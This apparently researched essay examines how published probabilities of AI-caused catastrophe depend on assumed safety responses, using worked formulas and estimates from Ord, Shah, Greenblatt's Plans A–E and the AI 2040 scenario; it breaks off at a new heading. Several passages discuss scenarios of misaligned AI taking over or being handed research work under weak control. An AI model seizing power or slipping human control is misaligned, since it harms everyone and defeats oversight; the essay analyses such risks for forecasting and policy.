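# How AI safety researchers' catastrophe estimates depend on their own field's success

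## What a published catastrophe probability includes

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Many of them think this harm could include an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Some estimate the probability that AI will cause one, and people in and around the field call this estimate a "p(doom)", for "probability of doom".

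People who publish catastrophe probabilities often also work to reduce them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, so the outcome depends partly on how well Hubinger's own team does its job. He must have assumed something, if only tacitly, about whether that team and others like it will succeed. An astronomer estimating the odds of an asteroid strike doesn't have to predict the success of her own work unless she is also trying to deflect the asteroid.

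Hubinger's "over 10%" has at least two readings. It could be the chance of extinction after all the research, company precautions and laws he expects over the decade, or the chance if AI companies carry on as they do now. He also said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) under human control. That suggests the second reading but doesn't settle it, since a person can believe that no plan exists today and still expect one in three years. Axios also reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Neither figure comes with a stated assumption about what people will do in the meantime.

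The *response* is everything people do to reduce the risk after the forecaster makes the estimate, including safety research, company precautions, regulation and international agreements. An *all-things-considered estimate* is a probability that allows for the response the forecaster expects. (Forecasters also use the phrase in a different sense, for a probability that defers partly to other people's opinions.) A *conditional estimate* is a probability that assumes a stated level of response. The *baseline risk* is the conditional estimate for a lower level of response, and it means little unless the forecaster specifies that level. The baseline could be effort frozen at today's level, or no safety research at all, which would give a higher number.

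A few forecasters, including the philosopher Toby Ord, say which kind of estimate they are giving. Some conditional statements also contain no numbers. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in the week of Hubinger's remark, wrote that he expects humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". His claim is about a world where one part of the response has failed, and he doesn't say there how likely that world is.

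People in the field often complain that p(doom) is vague, but most of their complaints are about something other than how much safety work an estimate assumes. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists four probabilities that the term can refer to, and King adds that there are about ten more. The four differ in their time span and in whether they assume that someone builds superintelligence or AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do), but none of them specifies an amount of safety work.

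Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the field's best-known pessimists, objects to the use of p(doom). His first objection, in a thread that the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces in full, is that "you want action-conditional doom", a probability that goes with a particular course of action. As a minimal fix, the post's author proposes separating the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from the chance all things considered. The difficulty of the problem is a separate question from how competently humanity will handle it.

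A commenter replied that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number could drastically overestimate the danger, and people would then mistake it for a forecast. This seems right as a warning about that particular baseline, which describes a world that will probably never exist, but it is a weaker objection to having a baseline at all. Another commenter wanted probabilities that depend on how misaligned AI systems turn out to be and on the strategy people use against the risk. Those are more useful for choosing between strategies, though they are much harder to estimate than a single number.

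### How the response enters the number

Suppose, to keep things simple, that the response turns out either adequate or inadequate. Let q be the probability that it is adequate, r1 the risk of catastrophe if it is, and r0 the risk if it isn't. The all-things-considered estimate P is then the average of the two risks, each weighted by how likely its case is:

P = q × r1 + (1 − q) × r0

A researcher might believe that the chance of an adequate response (q) is 75%, and that the chance of catastrophe is 8% with one (r1) and 40% without one (r0). The futures with an adequate response contribute 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.06, and those without one contribute 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, so the researcher publishes the sum, 16%.

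A reader can't tell from a published figure of 16% that the risk would be something like 40% without the response to it. A funder might take the 16% as a measure of how dangerous AI is when left alone, decide that it is tolerable compared with other problems, and stop funding the response. The risk would then rise towards 40%, because the published figure already included the effect of the response.

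The same formula can be rearranged as P = r0 − q × (r0 − r1), which is the baseline risk minus the reduction that the researcher expects from the response. Here P is 40% − 24% = 16%, so the expected success of other people's work (and the researcher's own) removes more than half of the baseline risk. If the researcher's view of AI stays the same but they lose some faith in governments and lower q to 50%, P rises to 24%. If they lower q to 25%, P rises to 32%.

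Two people can also publish the same figure but hold very different views of the risk. A second researcher might think that r0 is 20%, r1 is 12% and q is 50%, and the estimate is again 0.06 + 0.10 = 16%. The first researcher thinks that AI is very dangerous without an adequate response and that such a response would remove four fifths of the danger. The second thinks the danger without a response is half as large and that an adequate response would remove only two fifths of it. They would give a government quite different advice. Yudkowsky also complains that people who give the same number may have wildly different models.

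If "adequate" means "enough to prevent the catastrophe", then r1 is zero and r0 is 100% by definition, P reduces to 1 − q, and the formula no longer contains any information about AI. Yudkowsky's substitute for p(doom) comes close to this problem, because he would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. One commenter under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* pointed out that every policy leaves some probability of extinction, and asked whether he wanted the policy that leaves 50%, 10%, 1% or none. Another asked whose policy it was supposed to be, since a United Nations treaty is very different from a rule made by American regulators. In terms of the formula, the first commenter was asking for r1 and the second for a description of the response. A definition avoids the problem if it picks out something an observer could check without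 knowing whether humanity survives, such as a treaty with inspections that is in force before anyone trains a superintelligent system.

r0 is also hard to interpret because it is the risk in futures where an adequate response fails to arrive, and those futures are not a random sample. People might do little because early AI systems behaved well and there was little to fear, in which case r0 is lower than the risk of taking the response away from a future that needed it. Or they might do little because companies and countries are racing each other, which is itself dangerous and pushes r0 up. A researcher who says "40% without an adequate response" may be describing the risk when the response fails by itself, but a reader deciding whether to cut a budget needs to know the risk when somebody removes the response.

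Real responses also vary in degree, so some researchers give a separate risk for each of several levels of effort. The two-case version is enough to show that the forecast of the field's own success is contained in q and in the gap between r0 and r1.

### Effort that was coming anyway, and effort that the forecast causes

The calculation so far doesn't depend on anyone reading the estimate. If governments and companies had a 75% chance of acting whether or not they saw it, 16% would be right even if the researcher never published it. Publication adds a second effect, which people often confuse with the first.

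*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) is the standard account of how predictions can affect their own outcomes. It describes a solvent bank in 1932 that collapses because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. The sociologist Robert K. Merton contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. A footnote describes the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. This is now more often called a *self-defeating prophecy*, meaning a prediction that becomes less likely to come true because people believe it.

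Merton had already described how a prediction can help prevent what it predicts, in a 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* gives the example of twentieth-century warnings that population growth would lead to mass starvation. The warnings helped spur advances in farming that have since made the famine unlikely.

The famine case shows the difference between the two effects. An agronomist might privately expect plant breeders to raise yields and therefore put the chance of mass starvation low. Her estimate allows for effort that would happen anyway. By contrast, a writer whose frightening forecast leads to more funding for plant breeders partly causes their effort. One way to tell which effect is at work is to ask whether the risk would have been the same if the forecaster had kept quiet. Any difference is due to publication.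 Either way, the estimate includes the effort the forecaster expects.

To account for the first effect in the formula, the researcher has to estimate q correctly. The second effect is that publishing P changes q. Suppose the 16% estimate alarms enough ministers to raise q from 75% to 90%. The *realized risk*, the probability the world faces once people have responded, is then 0.072 + 0.04 = 11.2%. If the same estimate reassures people and q falls to 50%, the realized risk is 24%. The published figure is wrong in both cases, although the researcher made no mistake about AI or, until publication, about people.

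Most individual estimates probably move q very little, but some reach a large audience. Hubinger gave his figure in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios counted over 110 million views of Coxon's post. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, was calling senators to a briefing on AI's dangers the following week, though the article does not trace the briefing to the posts. An audience of that size makes it plausible that publishing an estimate could change q, but doesn't show in which direction.

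### A survey that leaves the response open

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) gives the clearest recent figures from within the field. It covers the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for people who lead work on existential risk, and reports the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed in February 2026 to make them public. The question was, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?"

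The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

The outcome in the question differs slightly from an existential catastrophe, and the question doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended in extinction would count. One respondent was thinking of a nuclear war following a collapse of civilization. "Permanent human disempowerment" was harder to interpret. One respondent would not count a future in which considered human preferences still have a major influence, even if today's kind of human is gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. A comment under the survey shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. The commenter put AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly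 agreed with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying the two puts the commenter's estimate of extinction through a takeover in that decade at roughly 9%.

The question also does not specify what response to assume. Because "the probability" carries no "if", a respondent might reasonably take it to mean all things considered. But respondents may also have answered for the world as it was going in February 2026, and none of the comments printed under the question states what level of effort it assumes. One commenter writes that competition between companies and countries means that "we build superintelligence", and cannot see how humans would keep control of it. This commenter may have considered the response and given it a low q, or may be describing the default course of events.

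Asked the survey's question, the researcher with the 40%, 8% and 75% might answer 16% if they allowed for the expected response, or 40% if they described a world where that response falls short. Both answers lie inside the survey's interquartile range, and the gap between them is two thirds of its width. We can't tell from the survey how much of its spread arose this way. Some of it surely reflects real disagreement about AI, but a reader who sees one attendee at 16% and another at 40% can't conclude that they disagree.

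Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, with a correlation of −0.25 between the expected year and the estimate. This is weak evidence that they were allowing for efforts to reduce the risk, because an earlier date leaves less time for research and treaties. But people who find AI alarming in general might give early dates and high risks without considering those efforts.

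According to the survey's note on interpretation, the respondents were self-selected and probably leaned towards people who had already decided that the risks deserve attention. A critic in the comments guessed that the invitations drew on circles representing perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and complained that attendees had received memos by prominent members of those circles to read. The reply was that many attendees had probably answered before they looked at the memos. The selection may well affect q as much as r0, since people who think safety work is hopeless have less reason to attend a summit about it.

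Survey questions can mention research effort. In 2021 Rob Bensinger surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, asking how likely it was that too little technical research on AI safety would leave humanity with a far worse future than it could have had. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces the wording. The question covers only the part of the danger that more research could have removed, but each respondent still had to guess how much research humanity would do.

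## How Toby Ord and Rohin Shah state the risk with and without a response

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He considers unaligned AI the largest risk, at one in ten, followed by engineered pandemics at one in thirty. He puts nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each.

Ord says in the book that these numbers allow for substantial efforts to reduce the risks. He contrasts them with estimates that assume "business as usual", under which concern about the risks, and the resources people devote to them, stay where they are today. His numbers would have been substantially higher on that assumption, but he thought publishing the higher numbers would mislead readers by overstating the actual chance of a catastrophe.

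Ord gave the higher figure in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview from the week his book came out. He put the chance of catastrophe this century at about one in three if people carry on mostly ignoring the risks while humanity's power grows. He compared this to Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver. Business as usual leaves two bullets in the gun. He expects people to remove one before anyone pulls the trigger, which lowers the risk to one in six, and he thinks a really determined effort could remove more or less both. He also wondered whether one in three should be the headline figure, since it is roughly the amount of risk that people could eliminate.

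The image simplifies Ord's view a little, because he says only that we will "probably" remove a bullet. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people remove neither bullet, a 60% chance that they remove one and a 20% chance that they remove both. The average risk is then 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 0, which is one in six. But if the chance of removing neither is 30% and the chance of removing both is 10%, the average is one in five. Ord's one in six is therefore an average only if the chances of removing neither and removing both are roughly equal. The two-outcome formula needs those chances, and Ord doesn't give them.

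He also dates a catastrophe unusually early, to the last moment when somebody could still have prevented it. For an asteroid, that might be the last day a deflection mission could launch, long before anybody dies. Anything people do after that moment doesn't count as part of the response.

### The missing baseline for AI

Ord's one in three covers all the risks together, and he doesn't divide it up when he gives it. His figures only place the AI risk under business as usual between 10% and about 27%. The risks other than AI make up about 7 percentage points of the one in six. If the response reduced only the AI risk, those other risks would still be about 7 points under business as usual, which leaves about 27% for AI. If it didn't reduce the AI risk at all, the baseline would be the published 10%. (This ignores overlaps between the risks and assumes that the response makes none of them worse.)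 The bottom of the range is unlikely, because Ord talked about AI and engineered pandemics when Koehler asked what efforts he had in mind. Doubling his 10% to get an AI baseline of 20% assumes that the response halves every risk equally.

Ord does split the AI estimate another way, into about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, which multiply to 10%. The 20% is conditional on the technology arriving but not on any level of effort, so it too allows for the response he expects. One of his reasons for the 20% is that the people trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful. His estimate therefore depends directly on researchers' opinion of their own prospects. If they became more hopeful for good reasons, it should fall even if an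 unaligned system would be just as dangerous as before.

It isn't clear which dangers Ord's one-in-ten estimate covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post, lists five candidates, including AI that seizes power, AI that obeys a malicious operator, and AI that destabilises nuclear strategy as a side effect. Ord mostly discusses AI seizing control. Which dangers are included also affects how much a response could reduce the risk, since better alignment techniques could do a lot to prevent AI from seizing power but nothing to stop a malicious operator from using an obedient system.

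The same post quotes Ord's warning that each estimate could easily be a factor of three too high or too low. An error that large would exceed the factor of two between one in three without the response and one in six with it. I think the difference is still meaningful, because the same mistake would probably affect both numbers. If Ord has exaggerated how dangerous these technologies are, both figures should come down, and the response might still halve the risk.

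### Why Ord expected people to act

Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues two main reasons for expecting a response. First, he thinks the power of AI and biotechnology will become impossible to ignore as they mature, and near misses will probably alert people to the danger. Second, he hopes that people who already worry about existential risk will persuade others before then. He says that if the risks are as large as he believes, this will become more obvious over time and people will react.

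Ord doesn't trust very far the argument that the response depends partly on the danger. According to this argument, a more dangerous technology gives clearer warnings, which lead to more effort, so the final risk rises by less than the danger does. In the extreme case, nobody would switch on an AI system that they knew would destroy them. But countries built nuclear weapons partly because of the destruction they could threaten. Ord also expects the evidence about AI to stay ambiguous, so that some developers will put the risk at 50% and others at 2%. Those who say 2% will be the ones who go ahead, so the outcome could depend on the least worried people rather than on average opinion.

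Covid was an early test of Ord's expectations about near misses. It was the sort of shock that he thought might make people take the risks seriously, though it wasn't an existential risk itself. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, he recalls having written that humanity would unite against a clear and present danger. It did so for a few months and then split along the usual national and political lines. Biosecurity experts had expected a burst of spending followed by neglect, but there was no such burst from the British or American government. This seems to me a reason to expect less from the response to pandemics than Ord did in 2020.

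Governments reacted more strongly to AI, although it had caused nothing as bad as Covid. In late 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and the United States and Britain each founded an AI safety institute. Ord calls the change in political opinion amazing. Over the same period, the largest technology companies began racing to build and release AI, and Ord worries that this will make it harder for developers to stop if they think a system is too dangerous. Progress in AI prompted both the political response, which lowers the risk, and the race, which raises it.

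### Risk that fell and risk that was lower all along

In the talk, Ord also distinguishes causal from evidential reasons for revising a risk estimate. He thinks existential risk from climate change has gone down since he wrote the book. Greenhouse gas emissions are on a much lower path than in the worst of the standard scenarios, partly because people acted to cut them. Ord calls this change causal. Scientists have also narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, so extreme warming looks less probable. He calls this change evidential, because we found out that the risk had been lower all along.

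A forecaster who publishes both a baseline and an all-things-considered estimate could show which kind of change has happened. Evidence that AI is easier to align than people feared should lower both estimates. A surprisingly strong treaty should lower the all-things-considered estimate but not the baseline, as long as the baseline keeps assuming the level of effort from some earlier year. If the forecaster was already almost certain of the treaty, it should hardly change either estimate. In 2020 Ord had already assumed a substantial response, so the political activity of 2023 gave him a reason to go below one in ten only to the extent that he hadn't expected it.

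Ord thinks the changes in AI have been mixed. He counts better governance as good and the racing as bad, and thinks the move to language models has both helped and hurt. Language models aren't inherently agents that pursue goals, and they have read so much human writing that the hard part is now making them care about human values, not teaching them what those values are. But they also need so much computing power that once-cautious research labs have come to depend on large companies that want products quickly.

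Ord doesn't give a new number in the talk. He says he had rounded the original figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks has moved that far. A true estimate that fell from 10% to 5% would therefore still appear as one in ten. The published figure could stay the same even if the response reduced the risk further than he expected, by as much again as the reduction he describes in *The Precipice*.

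### Shah's one in ten

In August 2019, AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a PhD student in Berkeley working on AI safety, for *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, asked how likely things were to go well by default, without additional safety research by "us". Shah said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90%, though he complained that this felt far too confident. The published summary gives his claim more exactly, as about a 90% chance that advanced AI won't cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", even without additional intervention from current longtermists.

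Longtermists think protecting the long-run future should be a major priority, and many of them work on AI for that reason. The remaining 10% is therefore an estimate of the risk if this one fairly small group did no further work. It leaves out misuse of AI and several other dangers, and Shah gave it before adjusting for other researchers' opinions.

People still put a good deal of effort into safety in that world. Shah expects AI to improve gradually, so that systems fail in minor ways before they can fail in catastrophic ones. Ordinary AI researchers would then notice the failures and fix their causes. He cites fairness as a precedent, because people did a great deal of research on it once they noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. He knows that others in the field disagree and expect companies to patch the visible symptom and release the system again. He told the interviewers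 that historical case studies of how AI researchers handle problems could change his mind.

Shah also thinks companies will be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everybody else. A reader objected that a company or country bears only a small part of the harm from human extinction, and so will take less care than it should. Shah agreed, and said this was why he worked on alignment. He thought people could take far too little care from an altruistic standpoint and the risk could still be fairly low in absolute terms. He thought an altruistic society would reduce the risk to below 1%, so 10% was already much too high.

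In the same exchange, Shah supposed ("Let's say") that action by longtermists could halve the risk, which would make his unconditional, or all-things-considered, estimate one in twenty. He called this number "very made up", even more so than the original one in ten. When the reader asked about a surprisingly large effort, Shah guessed that it would bring the risk down to one in 25 or one in 30. By these estimates, the first round of effort removes 5 percentage points, and a much larger one removes only another 1 to 1.7.

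Shah thought that extra work by longtermists probably wouldn't lead everyone else to do much more, and that additional research would bring diminishing returns. But he also said that if longtermists' actions were very successful, the risk might fall to one in a thousand, over thirty times lower than his guess for a world with far more effort. A forecaster who assumes success leaves out the chance that the effort fails, which an estimate based on effort alone has to include, so it would be badly misleading to read one in a thousand as the effect of a larger budget.

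### What sudden progress does to the value of the work

Shah's most important reason for optimism was that he expected AI progress to be gradual. He told AI Impacts that if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more. He trusted this figure less than his others because he didn't know what such a world would look like.

Later in his exchange with readers he said that this possibility should perhaps add about 5 percentage points to his estimate without longtermists' work and about 4 points to his estimate with it. The additions change the proportions:

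| | Without longtermists' additional work | With the work he expects | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 10% | 5% | one half |
| Added for sudden takeoff | 5 points | 4 points | one fifth |
| Total | 15% | 9% | two fifths |

The work removes half of the original risk but only a fifth of the added risk. Shah didn't explain why, but his earlier reasoning suggests an answer. Researchers can learn from systems that fail in small ways if progress is gradual, but if it is sudden, they have to solve the problem before they have seen it and may not get a second attempt. The ordinary AI researchers in his baseline also lose their chance to fix things for this reason.

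Even Shah therefore has no single answer to how much safety research reduces the risk. Someone who expected a sudden takeoff but otherwise agreed with him would estimate a higher risk and be less confident that the field could lower it.

None of these numbers is firm. Shah said that on another day he might have put the chance of safety at 80% or 95% instead of 90%, but probably not at 70% or 99%. His baseline risk could therefore have been anywhere from 5% to 20%, depending on his mood and the wording of the question.

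### Shah's view from inside an AI company

Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In the notes to 80,000 Hours' earlier interview, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, the interviewers placed him "somewhere in the middle" between people who expect disaster and people who dismiss the risk. He still seems fairly optimistic. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said he had found no argument strong enough to make him expect catastrophic misalignment by default. According to the interview's summary, he considers such an outcome "plausible but unlikely."

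His case rests partly on the technology and partly on a forecast of how people will respond. Developers train AI systems on tasks that last at most weeks, which he thinks is more likely to teach them to seek short-term rewards than to pursue ambitious long-term goals. He also expects many of the problems to show up early enough for researchers to work on them. His team tries to prepare for the problems it foresees between three months and five years ahead. If it isn't ready, he says, the options include slowing down, pausing development or going to governments. He doesn't take much comfort from how well today's systems behave, because he first worried about supervising systems more capable than people, and that problem hasn't fully arrived.

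His 2019 baseline relied on AI companies and their researchers to correct failures. His experience at Google DeepMind suggests that some fixes will come slowly even when everybody agrees on them, though it doesn't refute his earlier optimism. He told Wiblin that companies care about safety but can make only a few safety changes at a time, because a change that improves one property of a model can unexpectedly damage others. His team advises on whether to release a model but has no veto.

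### Comparing the two baselines

Ord and Shah both gave a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI, but under different conditions, which Shah compared in the exchange with readers. Ord's 10% includes a 50% chance that nobody builds superhuman AI this century, so his estimate is 20% if somebody does. Shah's 10% excludes the effect of longtermists' work, and his estimate falls to about 5% when he includes it. Shah thought this fourfold difference was not very much, given how uncertain both of them were. With his later estimate of 9%, the difference is a little over twofold.

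Ord and Shah also halve the risk from different baselines. Ord's assumes that concern and resources across all of society, including governments, companies and researchers, stay at about their 2020 level while the technology gets more powerful. Shah's removes only the additional work of longtermists and lets everyone else react. If a near miss frightened AI companies into hiring hundreds of safety researchers, Ord would count this as part of the response that lowers the risk, while Shah would already have counted most of it in his baseline.

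We would expect Shah's estimate of the risk to be higher than 10% if AI researchers saw systems failing and spent no more effort on the problem than they did in 2019. He gives no number for that world, and his 10% shouldn't be read as one. Ord's figure for a world without longtermists would probably lie between one in six and one in three, depending on how much of the awakening he credits to people like himself and how much to near misses.

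Each baseline suits a different reader. A donor who funds longtermist research wants to know what that research adds to what others will do anyway, which is roughly 5 percentage points by Shah's original pair of numbers. A government deciding whether the world can safely carry on as it is needs something closer to Ord's one in three.

### Whether a baseline can be clear enough

Ord gives his baseline only in passing because he prefers not to make his main estimate conditional on one. He told Wiblin and colleagues that business as usual is quite hard to define, since it could mean that effort stays at the same level or that it continues on the same trend. If spending on AI safety were growing by 20% a year, these two readings would differ about sixfold after ten years. Today's level also depends on when the forecaster is writing. The level in 2020, for example, didn't include the AI safety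 institutes that governments founded in 2023. Ord argues that an all-things-considered estimate at least has a plain meaning, because it is one's best guess at the chance that the event will happen.

Shah reports the same position in his exchange with readers, but adds that when he and Ord talked in person, Ord liked the condition "without action from longtermists". Ord therefore seems to object to vague baselines, and he accepts that a forecaster can name one clear enough to use.

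One reader noticed that people were quoting Shah's 90% estimate with different conditions, which gives Ord's worry some support. Bergal had asked about a world without additional safety research by "us", one summary said "without additional intervention", and a longer one specified current longtermists and extinction through adversarial AI. Taken literally, "without additional intervention" could exclude new effort by anyone. Shah chose the longest version as the best statement of his view. People tend to drop conditions when they repeat a number, and they are more likely to keep a short condition that names a group than "business as usual".

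An all-things-considered estimate doesn't remove the vagueness either. To arrive at one in six, Ord still had to imagine how much people would do, and readers can't see what he imagined. He acknowledges that it is awkward to make an estimate that depends on whether people follow the forecaster's advice. I think a baseline is clear enough when the remaining doubt about its meaning changes the number by less than the response does. Shah's baseline probably passed that test in 2019, but it would be harder to apply now. He wrote of the longtermists' actions as "our actions", and he now runs a safety team at Google, one of the largest AI companies. A forecaster using his baseline today would have to decide whether, without the longtermists, that team wouldn't exist or Google would have hired other people to do the same work.

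## Estimates broken down by how much is done

Ord and Shah each compare a world with some response against a world with less. But a response could be one AI company's voluntary promise or a treaty with inspections, and few people would expect the same risk under both. Some forecasters therefore give separate conditional estimates for several levels of effort.

The two-case formula extends to this easily. Number the levels from 0, the weakest, up to n, the strongest. Let qi be the probability that the response ends up at level i, and ri the risk of catastrophe if it does. Then

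P = q0 × r0 + q1 × r1 + … + qn × rn

The levels must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. With only two levels, q1 is the old q and q0 is 1 − q.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 25% chance of a weak response, which would leave a 36% risk of catastrophe, a 50% chance of a partial response, which would leave 12%, and a 25% chance of a strong one, which would leave 4%. The total risk is 9% + 6% + 1% = 16%. More than half of it comes from the weak response, although that has only a 25% chance of happening. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from "weak" to "partial" would lower the total by 0.1 × (36% − 12%) = 2.4 points, while moving 10 points from "partial" to "strong" would lower it by only 0.8 points. If both shifts are equally hard to bring about, this forecaster should focus on turning a weak response into a partial one.

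### Greenblatt's five levels of political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts futures by how much political will exists to deal with misaligned AI. Despite the title, there are five levels:

- **Plan A** requires strong international cooperation. It buys about ten years for extensive safety work, while AI capabilities grow slowly and under control.
- **Plan B** requires the US government to secure one to three years of lead time, which developers spend on safety.
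- **Plan C** relies on the leading AI company, which is two to nine months ahead of its competitors and uses that lead to work on misalignment. It aims to hand the work over to AI systems quickly, even if the handover is "janky".
- **Plan D** has very little support from the institutions involved. A small team inside the company gets a limited amount of computing power, tries to extract useful research from the AI systems, and prepares for a handover that might plausibly be safe.
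- **Plan E** has almost no dedicated effort at all, so the priority is to create some political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Takeover is narrower than existential catastrophe, since people could also ruin the future themselves. Greenblatt's estimates differ by a factor of about ten, compared with a factor of two in Ord's and Shah's original pairs, partly because he compares extremes. His Plan E is close to a world where nobody works on the problem, while Ord's baseline keeps effort at its 2020 level and Shah's excludes only the longtermists.

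The 68-point gap between Plan A and Plan E may not be due to effort alone, because the worlds that get Plan A may also differ in how dangerous AI is and how well people cooperate.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss Greenblatt's overall estimate of about a 35% chance, "just unconditional", that misaligned AI will take over. If this is the weighted average of the risks under the five plans, he can't give Plan E more than about a 41% chance, because the average would then exceed 35% even if every other future carried only Plan A's 7% risk. By the same reasoning, he can't give Plan A more than about 59%. These limits are loose, and he may not have had the same weights in mind on both occasions, but on these figures Plan E is less likely than not. The 35% already accounts for a good deal of expected effort, since it is less than half of what he thinks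 the risk would be with almost none.

In the same conversation, Greenblatt puts the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong with AI at about 50%. This includes misaligned takeover and cases such as authoritarians using AI to seize power, but excludes takeovers by AI systems that turn out to be reasonable. At least 15 of the 50 percentage points therefore come from something other than misaligned takeover. A response that works well against misalignment could leave these other risks unchanged, or increase them if it concentrated control of AI in a few hands.

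Plan A has the lowest risk, but Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on advancing Plans C and D, and he stresses the role of AI company staff and leaders. The extended formula helps explain how this can make sense. If work on level i lowers the risk there by 10 percentage points, total risk falls by 10 points multiplied by the probability of that level. The total therefore falls by 4 points if the plan has a 40% chance of being the relevant one, but by only half a point if that chance is 5%. Plan A also has only 7 points of risk left to remove.

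### An unlikely plan with a large effect

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario about a very ambitious response. The group's director is the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Greenblatt co-wrote the new scenario, and its recommended course is also called Plan A, but the other letters stand for different plans from his. In *AI 2040*, Plan D is the default race, Plan C spends a few months of America's lead over China on safety rules, Plan B does the same while trying to sabotage Chinese AI projects, and Plan S shuts AI development down.

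Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to prevent AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, and each verifies what the other is doing. Companies have to publish their AI research, which lets outsiders spot dangerous methods and competitors catch up. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at AI that matches top human experts, which they hope to keep under control. They then use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The authors call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, though they consider it "plausible enough to aim for".

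Kokotajlo gave both a conditional and an all-things-considered view in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded that month. Asked whether researchers would solve alignment with enough time, he said they probably would if people carry out Plan A really well. His all-things-considered view was that "we are not going to solve these problems in time". Quoting only one of these answers could make him sound like an optimist or a pessimist about alignment research, although both reflect the same view of how the research depends on time.

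The interview's summary also has numbers. The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even then. For the alternative he says that humans would more likely than not lose control of AI under current race conditions. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that "more likely than not" means a 60% risk of catastrophe in all the futures without Plan A. The totals are then

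0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 60% ≈ 58%

0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 60% = 51%

Plan A removes three quarters of the risk in the futures where it happens. But even at the top of the range for how likely it is to happen, it lowers the overall figure by only 9 points, from 60% to 51%, and at the bottom it lowers the figure to about 58%. An all-things-considered estimate can therefore stay high even when the forecaster knows of a response that would greatly reduce the risk if it were carried out.

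Raising the probability of Plan A by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.45 points, while cutting the 60% risk in futures without Plan A by one point lowers it by 0.8 to 0.95 points, because those futures are much more likely. Advocates therefore have to raise the plan's chances by about two points to match one point of risk removed from the other futures. Campaigning for Plan A might still be worthwhile if it takes little effort or if technical safety work is stuck. This gives Greenblatt a consistent reason to help write *AI 2040* while recommending that most people work on less ambitious plans.

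The 60% is a single figure for several different futures, and Plans B, C, D and S are unlikely to all carry the same risk. People often describe the default only in words. For example, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that the default trajectory has "a high likelihood of catastrophe". That research agenda includes misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in among the dangers, so its default covers more than loss of control.

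It is also unclear which plans count as "something like it", and whether the 15% applies to the loosest of them. The group has run about ten tabletop exercises that began with the United States and China informally agreeing to do something like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these went much better on average than the exercises without such an agreement, but he recalled about three failures. In roughly two, governments restricted computing power without making research transparent. They made little progress on alignment for several years, and then a new American administration lifted the restrictions. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

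Three failures in ten is worse than 15%, but the games are weak evidence of the true rate because there were very few of them and an informal agreement is far from a working treaty. In the group's standard exercises, the person playing the AI systems also decided whether those systems were aligned, so a game can be useful for exploring how people might react to misalignment but not for measuring how likely it is.

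### More effort doesn't always mean less risk

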